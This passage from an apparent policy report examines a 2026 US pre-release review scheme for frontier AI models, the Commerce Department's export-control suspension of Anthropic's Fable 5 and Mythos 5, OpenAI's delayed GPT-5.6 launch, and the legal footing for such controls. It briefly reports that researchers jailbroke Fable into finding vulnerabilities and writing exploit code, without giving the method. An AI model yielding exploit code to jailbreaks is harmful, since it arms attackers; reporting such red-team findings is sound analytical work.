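According to Görgen, Sacks told a senior White House official in May that he still worried the reviews might become mandatory one day, even after officials had rewritten the draft to include a disclaimer ruling out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that a voluntary program can become a template for a mandatory one. The order produces a test, a threshold, an agency in charge and a set of companies accustomed to submitting their models. A later Congress that wanted mandatory access could adopt all of this, require companies to submit their models and penalize those that didn't. The disclaimer would not prevent this, because Congress can override an executive order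 and any later president can revoke one, as Trump revoked Biden's.

Yet Congress could pass such a law without the order. The order makes a mandatory system cheaper and quicker to set up, but it doesn't supply the legal authority for one. It may not change what companies do very much either. CSIS notes that the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so it sees the order mainly as extending an existing practice to more agencies.

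Frazier and Rozenshtein think that having no procedure is the greater danger. Writing after the canceled ceremony, they argued that officials would get access to models anyway, through back channels and on terms that varied by case. If a serious AI-enabled attack came, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. They disagree with Sacks partly about whether heavy regulation is more likely to come from a modest procedure that grows or from a crisis with no procedure in place. Neither side had much evidence in May. Ten days after the order, the government acted against Anthropic before the new procedure had been built, which fits the warning about improvisation better than the fear of gradual growth.

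### The framework that the White House finished and kept

Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. In early July, *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and access rules with the companies and might announce the result within a week. No public text followed. On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

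The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to the White House to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but they may not have agreed to a final text. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document as the current draft and wrote that participants had raised the idea of another event, perhaps to continue the discussion.

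*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) is the most specific report on the framework's contents. Citing three people familiar with the policy, it reports that the framework would focus on the top models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-weight models.

This exemption makes a difference only for an American open-weight model good enough at hacking to be covered. Officials have most reason to see that kind of model early, because nobody can recall it after release. The practical arguments for the exemption are that open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that many come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to volunteer for a review led by American intelligence. But a model too weak to be dangerous would fall below the threshold even without the exemption.

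### The dispute over secrecy

The decision to withhold the framework drew criticism from several political directions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also attacked the secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. In September, more than 25 organizations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because the White House had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings.

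Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, had already written to the administration on August 4. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces the letter, which asks for answers on nine subjects within 30 days. Several concern gaps in the order, including what standards officials use, which laws they rely on, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. Another concerns changes to a model that officials request informally while the company faces a possible export control or other penalty. The senators complained that customers who can't predict when an American model will be restricted may turn to Chinese ones, and they wanted Congress to write the rules into law. They did not object to government intervention as such.

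The critics mostly weren't asking for the tests, whose secrecy is easy to defend because developers could train models to do well or badly on published ones. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organization, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the terms of participation and the identities of the trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or threshold. It sued on September 1, and its complaint quotes a White House official who reportedly told Axios, speaking of the framework, that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

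The government's answer in the lawsuit is hard to reconcile with that remark. On October 30 the government listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions, one of which protects properly classified information. Either the document contains classified material, or the official was speaking loosely. Another of the exemptions protects the government's internal deliberations, which fits poorly because officials had already gone over the document with a group of companies.

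The list also includes a May 24 draft of the executive order, from three days after the canceled ceremony, with a discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. That record might show how much the government's lawyers thought it could require of developers.

In late September, the administration added a public promise to its private framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

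The framework had not been published as of early December 2026, so outsiders don't know whether a participating company may release its model if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or has agreed to wait. De Mooy proposes that the model be released by default, and that officials who want more time have to name a legal power and give their reasons.

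## Did the voluntary scheme become licensing in practice?

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

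At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department, which uses such letters to notify a single company that a specified export needs a license. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restriction formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone three days after release.

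According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Even then, the company did not have full control over who could use Mythos 5. It wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

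### Two accounts of why Commerce acted

Anthropic said Commerce gave no specific reason in the letter. The company came to understand that officials had heard about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had used one to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

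Anthropic thought this far too little to justify a recall. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government held every developer to this standard. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the shutdown.

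Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't prove that the jailbreak would have worked only on easy flaws. Fable's underlying model was much better at hacking than its rivals, so an official might reasonably have feared that the jailbreak would also work on harder targets. Anthropic says it did not, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so there had been little time to look for one.

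Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different account. S&P Global (2026) reported in mid-July that Representative Pramila Jayapal had asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that no other department had to review the letter and none had. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licenses.

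The two accounts can both be true, since Amazon's report may have prompted an evaluation that led to the letter. CAISI's part is harder to explain because, according to Anthropic, its researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on June 12, their work was an odd basis for a shutdown. They may have reached that view later, or their first evaluation may have measured the model's hacking ability but not its safeguards. Kessler gave no findings or dates that would show whether either explanation is right.

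To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, even though Anthropic considered its use routine defensive work. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the product slightly worse for customers. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide a large allocation of computing power. It was already doing some of this.

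### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Fable was still offline when the government approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6. On June 24, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

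Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. There was a near precedent in the spring, before any executive order, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the earlier Mythos model to 70 companies (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic had already given that model to its first partners, and the dispute was over how many more could have it.

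OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview on June 26 with about 20 customers, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. Altman called the limited release "bad news" in a post, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It had agreed to it because it thought cooperation was the best path to a wide release within weeks.

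OpenAI described the vetting of customers more mildly than Altman had. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company as saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. But OpenAI also said, according to the same report, that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, so "feedback" evidently included the power to reject them.

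CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced a July 9 launch. A White House official objected to the wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The public got the model on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, 13 days later than OpenAI had intended.

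### From July to November

A week later, on July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organizations could get the restricted models that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program, Daybreak. Until then the companies had made that choice themselves, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026), drawing on CNBC's report, wrote that the companies would need government approval before bringing partners into any launch, and that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the executive order had called for, would handle the approvals. The White House again said that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's account of coordinating the expansion of Mythos 5 with the government is consistent with CNBC's report.

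GPT-6 Astra reached release more easily in September, although it was more dangerous. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber abilities, and the company itself slowed the release to add safety tests. American officials also reviewed the model. Altman stressed that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had not asked for any changes. On September 3 OpenAI released Astra to organizations in Daybreak and said paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. It blocked the model's most advanced cyber abilities in both versions. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) found Brockman's reassurance weaker than it sounded, because OpenAI did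 not need the government's approval to release the model.

Much less is public about how American officials handled the main releases of October and November, including Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. British testers had access to GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch, but that does not show whether anyone in the US government had asked OpenAI to delay it.

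### The argument that this is de facto licensing

No law required OpenAI to wait for approval of GPT-5.6, but it appears to have waited anyway, which is what critics mean by de facto licensing. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, argued that its voluntary testing program was really an involuntary system of preapproval. By June 26, after the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6, he considered the point proven, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime" built from legal powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

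Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he argues that when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because it had just watched the government force a rival's best models off the market.

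Kessler's testimony supports the claim that the scheme became licensing in practice better than anything the companies have said. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The order itself contains no penalty for staying out, but Kessler, the official who controls exports, was telling Congress that there was one.

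The White House's reply that it grants no permissions is formally right about GPT-5.6. But when the Anthropic controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements are compatible because Fable was under export controls at the time, so Commerce did have something to approve. Fable was therefore a case of actual licensing, and a license requirement for foreigners had made the model unavailable to Americans too.

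A defender of the administration could add that Commerce acted only after Anthropic had released the models, and that it lifted the controls after 18 days. That makes the letter look more like a temporary stop order than like model approval. Under a stop order, a developer can release first and risk being stopped. But it will feel less free to do so if a stop would do it serious harm, and Anthropic lost its two newest products overnight. OpenAI and Anthropic were both exploring stock market listings that month, and neither would have wanted to explain a forced shutdown to investors.

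Whatever the reason for the letter, Anthropic had not refused access. It had let government testers work on Fable for weeks before the launch, which weakens Conner's suggestion that the administration was punishing companies that did not comply with its requests. This is arguably worse news for other developers, because if taking part in the tests did not protect Anthropic, the safe course was to find out before launch whether officials had any objection, and to hold the model back if they did. Two weeks later, OpenAI showed officials its plans and did what they asked.

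Companies may also cooperate because it benefits them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading developers gain legitimacy from a partnership with the White House and can use it to help keep competitors out. One OpenAI executive had told *Politico* that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. This explanation fits Astra, which OpenAI was already holding back for its own reasons, but it fits GPT-5.6 poorly. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 fell below its own "Critical" threshold, had planned an open launch, and complained publicly when it could not have one.

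### How the three cases compare

Applied to these releases, the five questions that separate access from licensing get different answers.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to 30 | GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | GPT-6 Astra, to September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | Yes, to get the controls lifted | Not by law, but with the Anthropic case in view | Not by law, but OpenAI "of course" did |
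| If officials say nothing | The models stay off | OpenAI may release, but probably waits | Unknown, because officials answered |
| Burden of proof | Anthropic must satisfy Commerce | No published standard | No published standard |
| After a bad result, officials can | Keep the controls, or lift them in part | Ask for a longer preview, with export controls in reserve | Ask for changes or delay, with export controls in reserve |
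| Appeal | Negotiation, or a lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal | No formal decision to appeal |

For 18 days, then, the two Anthropic models were under licensing in every respect except that it began after release. The claim that a voluntary scheme turned into licensing depends mostly on GPT-5.6. For that model, the second row matters most, and the question is whether OpenAI released it because officials had agreed or because it was ready. When the preview began, OpenAI expected its human testers to need about two more weeks, and it released the model 13 days later, so it could have been following its own schedule.

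I don't find that very likely, given what Altman told his staff and that OpenAI had been ready to launch openly on June 26. The extra testing filled a delay the government had asked for, and OpenAI fixed the launch date only when the government's agreement became public. Still, nobody has reported what the company would have done if officials had stopped answering, and one release is little evidence of a regime.

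The answer is clearer for individual customers. A bank could use GPT-5.6 during the preview only if the government had cleared it, so a bank that got no response from officials had no access. If CNBC's sources were right, the same became true of Glasswing and Daybreak. The administration therefore came closer to licensing early customers than to licensing models, and its control over customers may have lasted longer than its control over models. Control over customers is less drastic because it ends for most users at general release. But if a developer never releases a model generally, as with Mythos, only the early customers ever get to use it.

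The Astra case supports a weaker claim, that the leading developers do not feel free to skip the review. Officials asked for no changes and are not known to have caused any delay, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have held the model back at their request.

### Power without published rules

An ordinary licensing law binds officials as well as companies. It specifies what officials must consider, often gives them a deadline, and lets an applicant challenge a refusal. Developers had none of these protections in June 2026, which is why some people who can accept government control over releases objected to this form of it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its statement on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

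Ball complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission. He thought even the administration did not know which safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. A Republican on the committee, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

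There is a case for giving officials some discretion, because a rule written in May might well not have covered the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June, and a letter can go out in a day. But the need for speed explains only why officials might act before writing a rule, not why developers still could not read, weeks later, the standard their models had to meet.

No obvious standard explains the public decisions either. In June officials wanted GPT-5.6 limited to customers they had vetted, although OpenAI rated it below "Critical". In September they asked for no changes to Astra, which had reached that level. OpenAI had already slowed Astra, blocked its most dangerous abilities and planned a phased release, so officials may have had nothing left to ask for. The White House had also finished its framework by then, which may also explain the difference. Or the standard may have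 loosened between June and September. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, including smaller developers trying to work out what their own models will need.

#### Retaliation and favoritism

Anthropic had particular reason to suspect unequal treatment because it was already in a long fight with the administration. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Anthropic had sued. Some of the president's allies also blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm over Mythos. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". On September 3, the day OpenAI launched Astra, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos,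 according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The government treated the two companies differently in June. Anthropic got an order with immediate effect that took its two newest models off the market, while OpenAI got a request and could still offer GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. Timing explains part of the difference, since Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. The limits on GPT-5.6 are also evidence against retaliation. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) took them as a sign that the government was no longer singling Anthropic out. Commerce also lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly, which it need not have done if the aim had been to hurt the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile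 truce". On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven, and the government's security concern may have been sincere even if officials acted on it faster against a company they disliked.

Conner is equally worried about what the same powers would allow in future. A president could hold back one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Officials could also privately demand changes to what a model says about politics before allowing its release, which Conner finds easy to imagine because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". Conner presents both as possibilities, not as things that have happened. Trump has, however, suggested that the US government could own a stake in the leading AI companies. Officials would then be deciding when companies the government partly owned, and their competitors, could release models.

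The government can favor some companies without meaning to. The companies that the White House briefed on its unpublished framework can design their safeguards and schedule their launches around it, while other developers have to guess. Customers face a similar problem. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman responded to the order by urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for "trusted-partner designation". That is sensible advice when there are no criteria, but it favors companies that can afford Washington lawyers.

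Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in June that appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out". OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers in the first GPT-5.6 preview. Outsiders don't know which customers the government accepted or rejected, or why, so they can't check whether it chose on security grounds.

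## Does the US government have the legal power to stop a release?

No federal law gives officials a general power to forbid the release of an AI model to Americans because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used its power over exports to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It had never used that power to control who could send questions to a model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allowed this, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

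### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell the Commerce Department how to exercise powers that Congress has already given it, but not to make a private company's product illegal to sell. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, after President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority. Mark and Scher apply the same principle to AI and conclude that an approval system would need new legislation.

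A president who wants to control releases before Congress grants that power has to rely on an existing law. Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industry and direct it toward defense needs. The act is a better basis for requiring information from a company than for stopping a sale.

The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June letter, argues that the act is an even weaker basis than export law for banning the use of a model. The act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The closest emergency order already in force, on foreign threats to American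 information technology, targets imports.

### The two grounds for the June letter

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone. An is-informed letter to a single company is quicker because it is private and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters concerned particular customers, often in China, that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often followed the letters.

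Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a license before the company provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He cited two legal grounds.

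One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find unknown flaws in major operating systems plausibly fits that description. The section's examples of interim controls include informing a person that an export needs a license, so using a letter was not in itself a problem.

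Under the act, the government should have identified the emerging technology before Commerce sent its letter, through a process that involves several agencies and notice to the public. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it. Jeffrey Kessler later testified that no other department had reviewed Commerce's letter, which suggests that Commerce did not follow the process for these two models, unless it was relying on an earlier, more general finding about AI.

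Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce issues under its export powers. This section lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

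The government could reply that a rule limited to China would miss a Chinese intelligence officer who used a front company in Toronto. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's second letter, of June 26, does mention an evaluation of "diversion risks". This is a reasonable argument for covering more countries than the regulation lists, but a weaker one for covering Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company had presumably vetted and who were among the people best placed to fix the problem.

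Both grounds also assume that export law covers AI models. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration has not enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

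### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's letter covered a Canadian programmer asking Fable to check some code, whether from Toronto or Boston. When the programmer is in Toronto, a few paragraphs of text travel to Canada, but the model runs on a server in the United States and its weights stay there. Nothing crosses a border when the programmer is in Boston.

The Boston case depends on the deemed export rule. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a California company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the Biden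 administration mostly exempted its own controls on emerging technology from this rule because of the harm to businesses in the United States.

The Harvard essay argues that Anthropic did not "release" Fable to the Canadian in Boston. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers, but never its weights, architecture or source code. If using Fable is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreigners inside the country, apart from Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

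The essay also compares Fable with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which runs but is nearly unreadable. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from it. A Fable user gets less than that, because the program never leaves Anthropic's servers.

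Commerce's own advisory opinions count against it in the Toronto case. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means, and legislators sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

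### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, thought its legal basis was at least "facially plausible". He distinguished between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and all use of it. Controlling the weights is the easiest to justify, but it would affect only foreign employees who handle the weights, since customers never receive them.

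The government's most promising argument is that a model's outputs can themselves be controlled exports. If the programmer in Toronto asks for a working attack on a hospital server and Fable supplies one, the reply may be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that Commerce already controls. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions to Toronto could be exporting technology, and it is hard to see why the answer should change because a model wrote them. On this theory, it hardly matters whether Anthropic released the model, because the user has received the controlled information in full.

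Most of Fable's answers are harmless, so this argument alone would support a ban only on certain replies. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government must also argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, made roughly this case. By his account, a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon", officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative response to such a finding, because it stops the possible export before the technical argument is settled.

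Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's abilities, selling access resembles selling the model gradually. Harvard Law Review responds with the object-code comparison again, since the regulations do not treat laborious reconstruction from object code as a release.

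The outputs argument seems stronger than the one about distillation, but Lutnick did not make it. He imposed the license requirement on the two models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so a ban on access controls only potential technology. Commerce could fix part of this with another letter naming the items and the kinds of output it was worried about. It would still have to show that only a complete ban would work, which depends on how good the developer's filters are.

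### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving American citizens and permanent residents, but checking passports at login would not have been enough to separate them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents that send requests without anyone logging in. A single American corporate account might carry requests from hundreds of foreign employees. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, few companies would have tried to separate their users over a weekend.

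The reach of this power therefore depends partly on a developer's identity checks. A developer that had verified every user's nationality in advance could have cut off only its foreign customers. Export law is also poorly suited to preventing misuse by American criminals, who are entitled to the same model as any other citizen.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. A developer cannot publish weights on the internet for Americans only, so a license requirement imposed before release could in effect prevent publication. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable, though it seems a better fit for a model that people can download. If courts agreed, export controls would be least useful after an open-weight release, when nobody can recall the model.

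Lutnick kept the power when he began to relax the controls. In his June 26 letter, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

### What judges have decided so far

Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued the government in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency laws. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force, so the suit may never produce a decision on the merits.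 Legion could argue that the case should continue because Commerce might send another letter at any time.

Suing over export controls is also unusually difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. To win, a company therefore has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded the authority Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Showing that it gave poor reasons is not enough, so the meaning of "export" and "release" could decide the case.

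Two rulings in Anthropic's separate fight with the Pentagon give some idea of how judges might react. They concern the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk under laws about what the military and its contractors may buy, not the release of a model. On August 27 a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one such designation for violating Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the Administrative Procedure Act. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence for the designation as "slim." The judge added that officials do not get a "blank check" to punish their critics just by mentioning national security, as quoted by Dent (2026) in *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*.

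On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can keep removing the company's products from its systems while that request is pending.

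The appeals court's decision matters more for Legion, because it sets precedent for the trial court where Legion sued. It suggests judges there would hesitate to second-guess officials on how dangerous Fable was. They would probably defer less to officials on whether answering a prompt counts as an export, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means.

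### What would limit a licensing law

Congress could avoid most of these arguments by passing a law that plainly requires approval before a model's release. Such a law would also largely overcome objections based on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court will not find a power of vast economic or political importance in vague statutory language. That doctrine is a problem for the June letter because the government relied on a general export law to withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people.

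If Congress passed a law letting an agency approve releases, and the agency later decided to approve training runs too, developers would question whether Congress had authorized that. A very detailed law would leave less room for that dispute, but it would go out of date quickly. Mark and Scher think slow agency rulemaking is the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation, larger than the Constitution.

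#### Free speech

The First Amendment probably protects some parts of a model and not others. In the leading case, from the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written. The courts that heard his case treated source code as speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. The decision never became binding precedent, so the question is still open.

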